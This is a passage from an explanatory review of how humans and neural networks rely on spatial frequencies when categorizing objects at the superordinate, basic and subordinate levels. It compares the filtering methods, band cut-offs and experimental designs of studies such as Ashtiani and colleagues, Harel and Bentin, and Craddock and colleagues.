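# Spatial frequencies in object categorization by humans and vision models

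## Spatial frequency, levels of categorization and how reliance is measured

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Broad areas of light and shade have low spatial frequencies because they vary slowly, while edges, fur and feathers vary quickly and have high ones. Almost every photograph contains both, and a computer can separate them, so experimenters can show someone only the coarse or only the fine part of a picture. Vision scientists have long used such pictures to find out what people need to recognize an object. More recently, they and machine-learning researchers have run similar tests on artificial neural networks, programs that learn to label images from many examples.

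The results depend on how specific a label the task requires, since telling a duck from a car may take less detail than telling a duck from a pigeon. They also depend on how experimenters measure the "use" of a frequency band, because the results can differ between several measures that sound alike.

### An image as a sum of gratings

A digital greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high the sum has the form

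I(x, y) = Σ A(u, v) · cos[2π(ux/W + vy/H) + φ(u, v)]

where I(x, y) is the brightness at one pixel. Each pair (u, v) picks out one grating, which completes u cycles from left to right and v cycles from top to bottom. On a square image its spatial frequency is √(u² + v²) cycles per image, and the ratio of u to v sets the tilt of the stripes. The grating with u = v = 0 has no stripes and is simply the average brightness. At the other extreme a cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel, so a picture 224 pixels wide, a standard input size for neural networks, can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side. The transform loses nothing. Adding all the gratings together again gives back the original picture.

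Every grating has an amplitude A, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase φ, which sets where the stripes fall. According to *Advanced Image Representation*, a chapter of an online textbook, a picture that keeps its phases but loses its amplitudes often stays recognizable, though it looks flat, while one that keeps its amplitudes but has scrambled phases becomes a jumble. This is because an edge is a place where gratings of many frequencies all pass from dark to light at the same point. Shifting each grating by a random amount removes the edge, even though every grating is still present at full strength. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* used pictures with natural phases and random amplitudes, and these largely kept their edges. Phase noise, a distortion common in categorization experiments, disturbs how the gratings line up but leaves the energy at each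 frequency unchanged.

Energy, or power, is amplitude squared, and in photographs of the natural world it sits mostly at low frequencies. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, starts from the observation that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. They usually belong to the same surface, so brightness mostly changes slowly, and slow gratings do most of the work of describing it. A second assumption gives the exact shape of the decline. If zooming in or out leaves the statistics of images unchanged, then stretching the frequency axis may rescale the power spectrum but cannot alter its form, and only a power law has that property:

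power(f) = C / f^γ

Measured values of γ are typically near 2, so amplitude falls roughly as 1/f. Individual images deviate from this, and some classes of image deviate considerably. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* treats medical scans as one such class. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, studied the same regularity by modeling how scenes are built. Their model places opaque shapes, such as disks, in random layers with no preferred scale, and each shape hides part of what lies beneath it.

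Under an inverse-square law, with γ exactly 2, every octave (a doubling of frequency) carries the same total energy, which matters for the choice of bands. Doubling the frequency divides the power of a single grating by four, but each octave contains four times as many gratings as the one below it. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the gratings below 28 cycles per image make up about a sixteenth of those up to 112 cycles but hold about 70 percent of the energy. White noise has equal average power at every frequency, so it overwhelms the weak fine gratings first.

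An image's spectrum alone doesn't determine what the image shows. Simoncelli describes generating images with the natural 1/f^γ spectrum and random phases, and the results always look like clouds.

### Filtering a picture of a duck

A spatial-frequency filter multiplies the amplitude of each grating by a number, usually between 0 and 1, leaves the phases as they are, and transforms the result back into a picture. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, filtered greyscale photographs of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars with Gaussian functions. Their low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, is

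Low(u, v; F) = exp{ −[(u/M)² + (v/N)²] / (2F²) }

Here M and N are the highest frequencies in the two directions and F is the cut-off, as a fraction of them. The high-pass filter removes low frequencies and is what the low-pass filter leaves over:

High(u, v; F) = 1 − Low(u, v; F)

A band-pass filter keeps a middle range. It is the difference between two low-pass filters with cut-offs F₁ < F₂:

Band(u, v) = Low(u, v; F₂) − Low(u, v; F₁)

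Ashtiani and colleagues set F₁ to 0.25 and F₂ to 0.60. They use the Low filter with cut-off F₁ for the low band, the High filter with cut-off F₂ for the high band, and the remainder for the intermediate band. The three filters add up to 1 at every frequency, so the three filtered pictures add up to the original.

Through the low-pass filter, a duck photographed from the side is a soft grey shape with a heavy body, a neck, a small round head, and patches of light and dark where the plumage changes colour. The feathers and sharp outlines are gone. The intermediate band shows the thicker contours, such as the line of the bill and the edge of the folded wing, but weakens the broad shading that made the body look solid. The high band leaves faint, fine outlines and feather edges on a flat grey background, with very little to distinguish a dark bird from a pale one.

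These bands overlap. A Gaussian low-pass filter of this form still passes 61 percent of the amplitude at its own cut-off and 14 percent at twice the cut-off. The high-pass filter passes 8 percent of the amplitude at the lower cut-off of 0.25, well inside the "low" range. Natural images have larger amplitudes at low frequencies, so on a 1/f spectrum what leaks through at 0.25 is about half as strong as what the filter passes at 0.60. A high-frequency image of a duck made this way therefore retains a faint trace of the duck's coarse shape.

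Other filter shapes reduce this leak but have different faults. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) compared four of them in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*. A filter that drops from 1 to 0 at the cut-off separates the bands cleanly but adds visible ripples, or ringing, across the picture. The Butterworth filter is a compromise. Its low-pass form is 1 / [1 + (f/f₀)²ⁿ], where f₀ is the cut-off and a larger n makes the filter steeper. Perfetto and colleagues recommend n = 2.

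The Gaussian blur in photo-editing software is a Gaussian low-pass filter. Blurring with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the amplitude at about 0.187/σ cycles per pixel. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ = 4 therefore halves the amplitude at 10.5 cycles per image.

### Animal, bird, duck

A photograph of a duck can be labeled "animal" (the superordinate level), "bird" (the basic level, roughly the everyday one) or "duck" (the subordinate level). This scheme comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, and studies differ in how many of its levels they test. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) tested only the superordinate level, asking whether a scene showed an animal or a vehicle.

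Experiments test a level of categorization by requiring a choice between alternatives. Ashtiani and colleagues paired animals with cars for the superordinate task, birds with cats or dogs for the basic task, and ducks with pigeons for the subordinate task. The duck stays the same across the tasks while the alternatives become more similar to it. This design is sensible, but each result depends on the alternatives chosen. A duck and a car have very different outlines, so coarse shape helps to tell them apart. It would not help to tell a duck from a wooden decoy, although that is also a superordinate distinction, between an animal and a non-animal.

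Larger comparisons of people with networks often use a different format. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) offered sixteen labels, including bird, cat, bear, truck and oven. Most are basic-level names. For a duck, the correct answer is "bird", and the wrong answers include other animals, machines and furniture. A single accuracy figure therefore combines distinctions between similar categories with distinctions between dissimilar ones.

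### Cycles per image and cycles per degree

Cycles per image measure frequency against the picture. Cycles per degree measure it against the eye, in degrees of visual angle; at 57 centimetres from a screen, the distance Perfetto and colleagues used, one centimetre covers about one degree. The conversion is

cycles per image = cycles per degree × width of the image in degrees

Subramanian and colleagues found that noise disrupts people's recognition of objects most when it falls in the octave from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. That octave is about 9 to 19 cycles per degree when the picture is 3 degrees wide, but about 2.5 to 5 cycles per degree when it is 11 degrees wide. The difference matters because the contrast a person needs to see a grating depends on its frequency in cycles per degree.

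Only the first unit applies to a network, because its input has pixels but no viewing distance. Subramanian and colleagues ran their human experiment online, and each participant sat at whatever distance was comfortable, so the study's octave has no single value in cycles per degree either.

Papers also use different cutoffs for "low" and "high" spatial frequencies. The table compares three of the studies above with *Interaction between central and peripheral vision*, an experiment with filtered indoor and outdoor scenes.

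| Study | Picture size used in the conversion | Low band: upper limit | High band: lower limit | 28–56 cycles per image equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 11° | 2 per degree (22 per image) | 5 per degree (55 per image) | 2.5–5.1 per degree |
| De Cesarei and colleagues | 11.6° | four settings, 0.5–5.5 per degree (6–64 per image) | four settings, 0.9–10.4 per degree (11–121 per image) | 2.4–4.8 per degree |
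| *Interaction between central and peripheral vision* | 30° | 2 per degree (60 per image) | 6 per degree (180 per image) | 0.9–1.9 per degree |
| Perfetto and colleagues | 39° | 1 per degree (39 per image) | 6 per degree (232 per image) | 0.7–1.4 per degree |

The low band used by Perfetto and colleagues has a lower cutoff than that of Ashtiani and colleagues in cycles per degree (1 against 2), but a higher one in cycles per image (39 against 22). At 39 cycles per image, it includes part of the octave that matters most in the masking study. Two papers can therefore agree that "low frequencies suffice" while referring to quite different images.

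Small differences in method can shift a comparison by an octave. De Cesarei and colleagues showed pictures 14.8 degrees wide and 11.6 degrees high, and their published conversions use the height. Studies also define "cut-off" differently. It is the frequency at which 61 percent of the amplitude remains in Ashtiani's filter, half in Perfetto's, and none in De Cesarei's, which fades out over three octaves. The values of 2 and 5 cycles per degree in the first row are approximate. Ashtiani and colleagues put their monitor's resolution at about 7 cycles per degree, but a picture 300 pixels wide across 11 degrees can carry 150 cycles, or 13.6 per degree. If M and N in the filter formula stand for the picture's limit, the cut-offs would be about 3.4 and 8.2 cycles per degree.

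### Information, reliance and four kinds of measurement

The information in a frequency band is what an observer could use after being trained on it, while reliance is what the observer actually uses. The two differ even in simple cases. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, a statistical classifier given only the amplitude spectra of photographs, without phases, distinguished scenes of mutilation or disgust from neutral ones 70 to 75 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent). But people who sorted the same kinds of scene at a glance made very little use of amplitude alone.

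Training and testing a model on a single frequency band measures how much information useful for the task that band contains. Ashtiani and colleagues did this with two models based on stored image patches, training them on low-pass pictures when the test pictures were low-pass. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did it with deep networks and much harsher filters, which keep or discard a sharp-edged square of the spectrum. The networks learned to classify high-pass pictures even though some were so faint that a person can barely see anything in them. If a model succeeds, the band contains enough information to do the task to that standard. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better model might have found it. Neither result shows whether or how a model trained on ordinary photographs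 uses the band, because that model was trained on the whole spectrum.

Filtering images only at test comes closer to measuring reliance. De Cesarei and colleagues tuned their networks on intact pictures of animals and vehicles and then tested them on filtered ones. If accuracy holds up, the remaining frequencies were sufficient for that observer without further training. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the observer may have needed the missing band or the filtered picture may have been too unlike anything in its training. The test can also miss reliance when two bands carry the same information, since an observer can use both and lose no accuracy when either one is removed. *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition* partly addresses this with a variant called SF Bubbles, which reveals a few randomly chosen bands on each trial,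 so that each band appears in many combinations and the analysis can relate correct answers to the bands that were visible.

The treatment of contrast can determine the result of a filtering test. High-pass pictures naturally have low contrast. When Perfetto and colleagues left it unchanged, people identified the correct scene type out of six 17 percent of the time, which is the chance rate. When contrast was equalized across all versions, accuracy was 54 percent, level with low-pass pictures. Filter shape also mattered. With the same cut-offs, a sharp filter favoured the low band and a Gaussian filter favoured the high band. Perfetto and colleagues conclude that equalizing contrast is essential. *Interaction between central and peripheral vision* did not equalize it, on the ground that doing so can impair the intrinsic properties of filtered pictures. Both choices are defensible, but they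 measure different things. Equalized pictures test how people use a band's structure at a fair contrast, while unequalized pictures test how they use the band as it actually occurs in photographs.

Adding noise to one band corrupts that band without removing anything from the image. In critical-band masking, the method Subramanian and colleagues used, the experimenter measures how much noise in each octave lowers accuracy to a fixed level. A Fourier heat map applies the same idea to networks, one grating at a time. If noise in a band does not reduce accuracy, the observer probably used that band little or could do without it. Sensitivity to a small amount of noise is good evidence that the observer relies on the band, but it does not show that the band alone would be enough. Noise can also reduce accuracy by adding false structure as well as hiding real structure.

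Filtering and masking can lead to different conclusions about which frequencies the same observer relies on more. Suppose an observer bases its decision on a score, which is the sum of the signal S in each band multiplied by that band's weight W. Removing a band lowers the score by W × S, while adding noise of power P to the band increases the score's variance by W² × P. Let the low band have a signal of 4 and a weight of 1, and the high band a signal of 1 and a weight of 2. Removing the low band lowers the score by 4 and removing the high band lowers it by 2, so filtering suggests that the observer relies more on low frequencies. Noise of power 1 adds a variance of 1 in the low band and 4 in the high band, so masking suggests that it relies more on high frequencies. People and deep networks are far from linear, but the stronger low-frequency signal in natural images affects them too, and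 Subramanian and colleagues note that the two approaches give different results in people.

The spectrum of adversarial perturbations is the least direct of these measurements. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image from the altered one and take the Fourier transform of the difference. For the toy observer this spectrum would be informative, because the lowest-energy change that shifts its score by a given amount has amplitudes proportional to its weights, which agrees with masking. For a deep network the spectrum depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation, so Yin and colleagues warn that its statistics are not a well-defined object of study. The label "high-frequency" can also mislead, because a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies counts as high-frequency compared with a natural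 image.

The spectrum shows the frequencies at which one attack easily caused errors, but the model may be vulnerable at others too. Several unsuccessful defences used JPEG compression on the assumption that it removes high frequencies and the perturbations with them. But a network can also be fragile at low frequencies, and an attacker who searches there should find errors easily.

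## Which frequencies people need at the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels

Most evidence on people comes from filtering experiments, in which participants categorize pictures with either the fine detail (high frequencies) or the coarse structure (low frequencies) removed. The results are most consistent at the subordinate level, where people generally need high frequencies more than low ones to tell one kind of bird or airplane from another, although faces are an exception. The results conflict at the basic and superordinate levels, and psychologists disagree about at which level people first categorize an object.

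### Ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars

Ashtiani and colleagues showed each picture for 12.5 milliseconds, a single frame of the monitor. A grey screen followed for another 12.5 milliseconds, then a mask of visual noise for 150 milliseconds to cut short any further processing of the picture. Participants then pressed one of two keys as quickly and accurately as possible. Each session began with 20 practice pictures with feedback, followed by 240 pictures without it. In the filtered sessions, the 240 pictures included 40 from each category in each of the three bands, shown in random order.

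Each session used only one pair of categories. Ten people did each of the four superordinate pairs (one kind of animal against cars) and each of the four basic pairs (ducks or pigeons against cats or dogs). Twenty did the only subordinate pair, ducks against pigeons. Accuracy was almost the same for pairs at the same level, so the superordinate and basic results don't depend on one particular animal, but the subordinate result can't be checked this way because it comes from a single pair.

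At the superordinate level, people told animals from cars very accurately in the low band. Their accuracy fell slightly from the low band to the high one, but the decline was not statistically significant, and they did well in all three bands. At the basic level (birds against cats and dogs) and the subordinate level (ducks against pigeons), accuracy was lowest in the low band and rose with frequency, more steeply at the subordinate level. In the high band, accuracy was almost equal across the three levels. The effect of frequency depended significantly on the level (F = 10.5, p = 0.0001). Two models based on stored image patches showed similar trends, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the pictures and not from anything peculiar to human vision.

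Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are both sufficient and necessary for superordinate categorization. The results show that they are sufficient but not that they are necessary, because people who saw only the high band also separated animals from cars with little trouble. Removing the low frequencies did reduce accuracy, which was significantly higher for intact pictures than for intermediate-band or high-band ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between intact and low-band pictures.

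Sorting ducks from cars probably does tap a superordinate distinction, although someone who does it 240 times may treat it as a choice between two basic-level categories and never think about animals. Loschky and Larson (2010) found that when a mask followed a scene by less than 72 milliseconds, people were more sensitive to the difference between natural and man-made scenes than to differences between basic-level categories. Basic-level choices that crossed the natural/man-made boundary behaved like superordinate ones, and the choice between ducks and cars crosses that boundary too.

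### When a category name comes before the picture

Other studies use category verification, in which participants see a name such as "dog", then a picture, and decide whether the two match. Collin and McMullen (2005), in *Subordinate-level categorization relies on high spatial frequencies to a greater degree*, used this task with filtered pictures of animals and vehicles at all three levels. Saneyoshi and Michimata (2014), in *Categorical and coordinate processing in object recognition depends on different spatial frequencies*, report that the set had 36 subordinate kinds, six basic categories and two superordinate ones.

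Later papers give conflicting accounts of the results. Harel and Bentin (2009), in *Stimulus Type, Level of Categorization, and Spatial-Frequencies Utilization*, write that filtering made almost no difference at the basic level ("dog") or the superordinate level ("animal"), but that at the subordinate level ("collie") people were slower and less accurate with low-pass pictures than with high-pass or intact ones. Craddock, Martinovic and Müller (2013), in *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing*, write that low-pass filtering impaired categorization at the basic level as well as the subordinate level. Ashtiani and colleagues write that accuracy with low-pass pictures was highest at the basic level, and that people relied on higher frequencies at the superordinate and subordinate levels.

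All three accounts report that low-pass filtering impaired subordinate categorization. At the basic level, the most credible account is Harel and Bentin's, that it had little effect. *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition* reports the same, and the 2005 paper's title contrasts the subordinate and basic levels. The superordinate level is less certain, but two of the three accounts report that filtering made little or no difference.

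Harel and Bentin doubted that findings for animals and vehicles would carry over to faces. They showed 22 students pictures of faces, cars and airplanes for 300 milliseconds each. Each picture followed a basic-level name ("airplane") or a subordinate one ("combat jet"). Low-pass pictures kept frequencies below about 10 cycles per image, and high-pass pictures kept those above about 65. The subordinate names divided airplanes into airliners and combat jets, faces into Chinese and Israeli, and cars into European and Japanese makes. The students scored only 53 percent on cars even when the pictures were intact, so Harel and Bentin dropped cars from the analysis.

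At the subordinate level, low-pass filtering slowed students more than high-pass filtering did on airplanes, but less on faces. Compared with intact pictures, students took about 80 milliseconds longer to verify low-pass airplanes and about 20 milliseconds longer to verify high-pass ones. For faces, the delays were about 17 milliseconds with low-pass pictures and 87 with high-pass ones. At the basic level, both filters slowed students equally on airplanes, but only high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, slowed them on faces. Neither filter affected basic-level accuracy, which averaged 94 percent.

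Harel and Bentin suggest that people judge the race of a face mainly from the arrangement of its features, which survives blurring. For airplanes, they point to the row of windows along an airliner's body, which is visible in a high-pass picture but not in a low-pass one. Combat jets have no detail as conspicuous. This explanation fits the finding that the advantage of high-pass over low-pass pictures was about four times as large for airliners as for jets, though Harel and Bentin acknowledge that they proposed it after seeing the result.

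People also have more practice with faces than with airplanes. Harel and Bentin (2013), in *Are All Types of Expertise Created Equal?*, therefore repeated the experiment with 15 car experts and 15 novices. They measured performance as d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people discriminate better. On a preliminary test of whether two photographs showed the same model of car, the experts averaged 2.49 and the novices 0.45.

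In the main experiment, removing the high frequencies lowered the experts' d′ for European against Japanese cars by 1.25, and removing the low frequencies lowered it by 0.50. For faces, the losses were 0.41 and 0.91 respectively. Expertise with cars therefore doesn't make people use spatial frequencies for cars the way they do for faces. It is less clear whether expertise changes frequency use at all. The experts' pattern for cars differed from their pattern for airplanes, which Harel and Bentin treat as a sign of expert processing. But the novices were close to guessing on cars, with a d′ of 0.24, so there is no untrained pattern to compare with the experts'.

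### Living things and scenes

The experiment by Craddock and colleagues does not fit well with the idea that people use low frequencies to categorize at the broadest level. Sixteen people saw pictures of 296 objects for 750 milliseconds each, containing only frequencies below about 9 cycles per image (low-pass) or above about 47 (high-pass). In the superordinate task, they decided whether the object was living. In the other task, they gave the grammatical gender of its German name, which requires finding the name first and so generally forces basic-level recognition. In both tasks, people were slower and made more errors with low-pass pictures than with high-pass ones. The difference was not significantly larger in either task, for speed (p = 0.2) or for errors (p = 0.7).

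Craddock and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Between 110 and 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the response was larger for high-pass pictures and was the same whichever task the person was doing. The tasks differed only after about 330 milliseconds. They take this as support for models in which the first categorization happens at the same level whatever the task. That conclusion is stronger than the data require, because a study of 16 people could have missed a modest interaction, and the gender task adds a grammatical decision unrelated to the level of categorization.

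Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, used a version of SF Bubbles, which samples spatial frequencies at random instead of using fixed bands. Each trial showed a 333-millisecond video of a scene with random frequencies fading in and out. Thirty people sorted indoor scenes into offices, bathrooms, kitchens and bedrooms, another thirty sorted outdoor scenes into mountains, forests, coasts and fields, and a third group of thirty distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes. The program adjusted how much of the spectrum it revealed to keep everyone at about 75 percent correct. They then used regression to find which frequencies, at which moments, were associated with correct answers.

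| Task | Frequencies that predicted correct answers (cycles per image) | Peaks, in order of time |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, basic level | 8–128 | 20 at 42 ms, 32 at 92 ms, 33 at 200 ms |
| Outdoor scenes, basic level | 16–31, 10–12 and 1–4 | 21 at 42 ms, 11 at 100 ms, 3 at 267 ms |
| Indoor against outdoor, superordinate level | 3–54 | 12 at 58 ms, 22 at 100 ms, 10 at 167 ms |

Wiesmann and colleagues compared the two levels directly and found no significant difference in the frequencies people used at any given moment, although the basic-level range looks wider and extends higher, as one would expect if finer labels need finer detail. The test had limited power, because the method spreads its data over 40 frames as well as the whole spectrum. The contrast between kinds of scene was clearer, with frequencies from 23 to 38 cycles per image mattering more for telling rooms apart than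 for telling landscapes apart. Wiesmann and colleagues suggest that rooms share a layout and differ in their objects, such as an oven or a monitor, while a forest and a coast differ in openness and depth.

### Coarse-to-fine processing

Many vision scientists hold that the brain processes an image from coarse to fine. The magnocellular visual pathway carries low frequencies quickly, and the parvocellular pathway carries high frequencies more slowly. Building on this difference, the neuroscientist Moshe Bar proposed that low frequencies first reach the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and trigger an initial guess about the object's identity. That guess travels back to the inferotemporal cortex, where the brain matches what it sees with objects it knows, and leaves fewer candidates to tell apart using the incoming detail. For example, a blurred duck might look like a bird or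 a teapot until the sharp line of the bill shows that it is a bird.

Part of the evidence is that people recognize scenes faster and more accurately when a low-pass version comes before a high-pass version than in the reverse order. Wiesmann and colleagues object that such experiments usually compare only these two orders, at two to six points in time, and that people may adapt better to one order than to the other. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more recent support in *Low spatial frequency information more effectively activates scene predictions*. They measured the N300, an EEG response that is smaller for good examples of a scene category than for bad ones. They interpret a small response as a good match with what the viewer's brain predicted.

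A first guess can also mislead. Across the seven experiments in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, low-pass filtering significantly delayed recognition, but breaking a picture into fragments did not. The paper's explanation is that blur leads viewers to group the parts of the image wrongly, and this first grouping then influences later perception. This contradicts the view that coarse information always helps, but it is compatible with Bar's sequence, which only requires the guess to come early.

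The order of the peaks found by Wiesmann and colleagues varies with the categories being distinguished. The peaks run roughly from coarse to fine for rooms and from fine to coarse for landscapes, while for indoor versus outdoor scenes they rise and then fall in frequency. Some participants said they looked for "dead giveaways" such as mountain peaks or palm trees, which might explain an early use of high frequencies for outdoor scenes. Wiesmann and colleagues distinguish the order in which people use frequencies from the speed at which the brain processes them. Their data concern use, so the visual pathways could still deliver coarse information first while the viewer waits for more informative frequencies.

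The other common argument relies on reaction times to filtered pictures, but the results conflict. In the experiment by Ashtiani and colleagues, people responded fastest to low-band pictures and slowest to high-band ones at every level, whereas Craddock and colleagues found faster responses to high-pass pictures. A likely reason is a difference in contrast. Craddock and colleagues matched contrast across all their pictures after filtering. Ashtiani and colleagues describe no such step, so their high-band pictures would have been much fainter. A faint picture shown for 12.5 milliseconds should be slow to recognize even if the brain processes all frequencies at the same speed.

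### Which level comes first

Ashtiani and colleagues argue from coarse-to-fine processing that the superordinate level comes first. Low frequencies arrive before high ones, and they are enough to tell an animal from a car but not a bird from a cat or a duck from a pigeon. The visual system can therefore make the superordinate decision before the high frequencies arrive. The reaction times in their study seem to fit, since people were generally fastest at the superordinate level and slowest at the subordinate one.

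Faster categorization at the superordinate level does not necessarily mean that it happens first. People answer easy questions faster than hard ones even when they start on both at the same moment, and a duck is easier to tell from a car than from a pigeon because it looks less like a car. Mack and colleagues make this point in a 2009 paper, "Fastest does not necessarily mean first", which Craddock and colleagues cite.

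Another difficulty is that people were significantly faster with intact pictures than with high-band ones at all three levels, and about as fast as with low-band ones. If telling a duck from a pigeon meant waiting for slow high frequencies, they should have been about as slow with intact pictures as with high-band ones. Ashtiani and colleagues explain the faster responses by an early guess from low frequencies, which speeds up the rest of the processing. That may be right, but then we can't use the long reaction times to high-band pictures to work out how long people wait for detail in normal viewing, and the argument for the order of the levels depends on that figure.

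Better evidence for a superordinate lead comes from experiments with unfiltered pictures. Ashtiani and colleagues cite one by Wu and colleagues in which people responded by moving their eyes. At 120 milliseconds they could already identify the superordinate category accurately, while their basic-level accuracy was around chance. Because this result compares accuracy at a fixed early moment, the objection about easy questions applies to it less than to average response times, though an easier distinction would still show up sooner. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, people were also faster and more accurate at the superordinate level with natural scene images. The gap in Wiesmann and colleagues, 670 milliseconds against 851, is less useful because their superordinate task offered two answers and their basic-level tasks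 four, and having more options is enough to slow people down.

According to D'Lauro and colleagues (2008), Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in 1976 that people classify a typical object fastest at the basic level, such as "dog", and more slowly as "Dalmatian" or "living thing". *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* notes that this advantage holds across many natural and human-made categories, and even artificial ones created in the laboratory. The usual explanation is that members of a basic category share a shape. Dogs look broadly alike, but dogs, wasps and eels have no common shape, so a viewer recognizes a dog first and then recalls that dogs are animals.

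Bar's theory fits this view better than it fits Ashtiani and colleagues' view. Cheung and Bar argue that global shape is often enough to recognize an object at the basic level, and that low frequencies supply an initial guess about its identity. If so, coarse-to-fine processing would let people recognize a bird as a bird early, and no later than they recognize it as an animal.

Brain imaging gives the basic level some further support. Iordan and colleagues (2015) compared how well different parts of the visual cortex separate categories at each level. Early visual areas separated subordinate categories best, while higher areas that respond to objects separated basic categories about as well as subordinate ones. Both sets of areas separated basic categories better than superordinate ones. However, the study used categories with a clear basic-level advantage in behaviour, and its result concerns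 where in the cortex categories are distinct, not when they become distinct.

The level at which people first recognize an object can also depend on their expertise. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorize objects in their field as fast at the subordinate level (e.g. chipping sparrow) as at the basic level (e.g. bird).

Ashtiani and colleagues object that verification tasks make people read a word and connect it with a picture, which may take longer for some levels than for others. The rapid tasks have a different problem, because participants make the same choice hundreds of times and can look for whatever feature separates the two sets. The two kinds of result are compatible if people can detect broad visual differences before finer ones but would usually name a basic category first. Craddock and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which a coarse impression supports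 an early superordinate decision and the slow part of saying "animal" is finding the word. On that view, the rapid experiments show how soon people can detect a difference they are looking for, but not that people looking at a duck without a question in mind think "animal" before "bird".

### Why the experiments disagree

The four main filtering and sampling studies gave people quite different choices under the same names.

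| Study | Exposure | Superordinate choice | Basic-level choice | Subordinate choice | Low band ends / high band begins (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 12.5 ms, then a mask | one kind of animal or a car | duck or pigeon against cat or dog | duck or pigeon | 22 / 55 as stated; 38 / 90 from the pixel count |
| Harel and Bentin, 2009 | 300 ms | none | airplane, car or face | airliner or jet; Chinese or Israeli face | 10 / 65 |
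| Craddock and colleagues | 750 ms | living or non-living, 296 objects | gender of the object's name | none | 9 / 47 |
| Wiesmann and colleagues | 333 ms | indoor or outdoor | one of four rooms or four landscapes | none | no fixed bands |

The results probably differ mainly because people had to choose between different alternatives. In Harel and Bentin's basic-level task, a picture that did not match the name "airplane" was a car or a face. These have very different outlines, so the task is more like telling a duck from a car than a duck from a cat. That would explain why blurring reduced basic-level accuracy in Ashtiani and colleagues' experiment but not in Harel and Bentin's. The superordinate tasks differ just as much. In a set of ducks and cars, each answer has one typical outline. With 148 living and 148 non-living things, no single outline identifies the living ones, so people may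 have had to recognize each object before they could answer, and recognition was easier with high frequencies.

Differences in cut-off cannot explain the disagreement about blur at the basic level, because Harel and Bentin's low-pass pictures were blurrier than those of Ashtiani and colleagues, yet people coped better with them. The difference in blur may be even larger than reported, because the display limit that Ashtiani and colleagues give, about 7 cycles per degree, is probably wrong. It is half what their picture size implies, and the picture size seems right, since the pictures would cover roughly 11 degrees on a 17-inch screen 800 pixels wide at their viewing distance. If the filters follow the pixel count, the "low" band ended at about 38 cycles per image and kept between a third and three quarters of the amplitude in the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where noise disrupts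 people's recognition most. The finding that low frequencies are enough to tell animals from cars would then apply to a fairly mild blur.

Harel and Bentin's filtered pictures contained little of that octave, because their low band ended far below it and their high band began above it. *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition* similarly criticizes their high-pass pictures for keeping only very fine information, which is typically of little use for recognizing objects. The two filters delayed basic-level categorization equally, perhaps because both removed the frequencies people normally use.

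The effect of exposure time is harder to judge. A person who sees a blurred cat for 300 milliseconds has time to work out what it is, but a person who sees it for 12.5 milliseconds with a mask may not. Research that Ashtiani and colleagues cite found that the superordinate advantage persists at exposures from 25 to 500 milliseconds, but none of the four studies in the table varied exposure with filtered pictures.

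The class of object can reverse the result, as it did with faces and airplanes. Biederman and colleagues (1999), in *Subordinate-level object classification reexamined*, had already argued that "subordinate" is too loose a term. It covers telling a round table from a square one, a Mazda from a Ford, and a 3/8-inch drill bit from a 1/4-inch one, which require different kinds of visual information. Saneyoshi and Michimata apply the same criticism to Collin and McMullen's pictures. People might recognize a Volkswagen by its logo, which is fine detail, but a ladybug is round and a mosquito is narrow, a difference that is visible even in a blurred picture.

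Saneyoshi and Michimata's experiment used invented objects, each made of three simple solids. Participants saw two objects in a row and judged whether they were the same. Low-pass filtering slowed them by about 21 milliseconds when the objects differed in which solid a part was attached to. When only the part's position on the solid differed, high-pass filtering slowed them by about 25 milliseconds. Saneyoshi and Michimata link this second kind of difference to telling members of one category apart, so on their account fine distinctions can depend on low frequencies. The evidence for a reversal is weak, since results for high-pass and low-pass pictures did not differ significantly in either task, and participants did not have to name or categorize anything.

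The results of the experiment by Ashtiani and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of birds. Ducks and pigeons seen from the side have similar bodies and differ in the bill, neck and plumage, so blurring the images removes much of what separates them. Telling a flamingo from a penguin is just as much a subordinate-level task, but it would be easy even with blurred images.

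## What feature-based models do with the same filtered images

If blurring removes most of what separates a duck from a pigeon, a computer program should also sort the same blurred pictures poorly. In a 2017 study, Ashtiani and colleagues tested this with two versions of HMAX, a model of the visual cortex that was already old-fashioned by then. Both versions are feature-based, meaning they compare an image with small stored patches.

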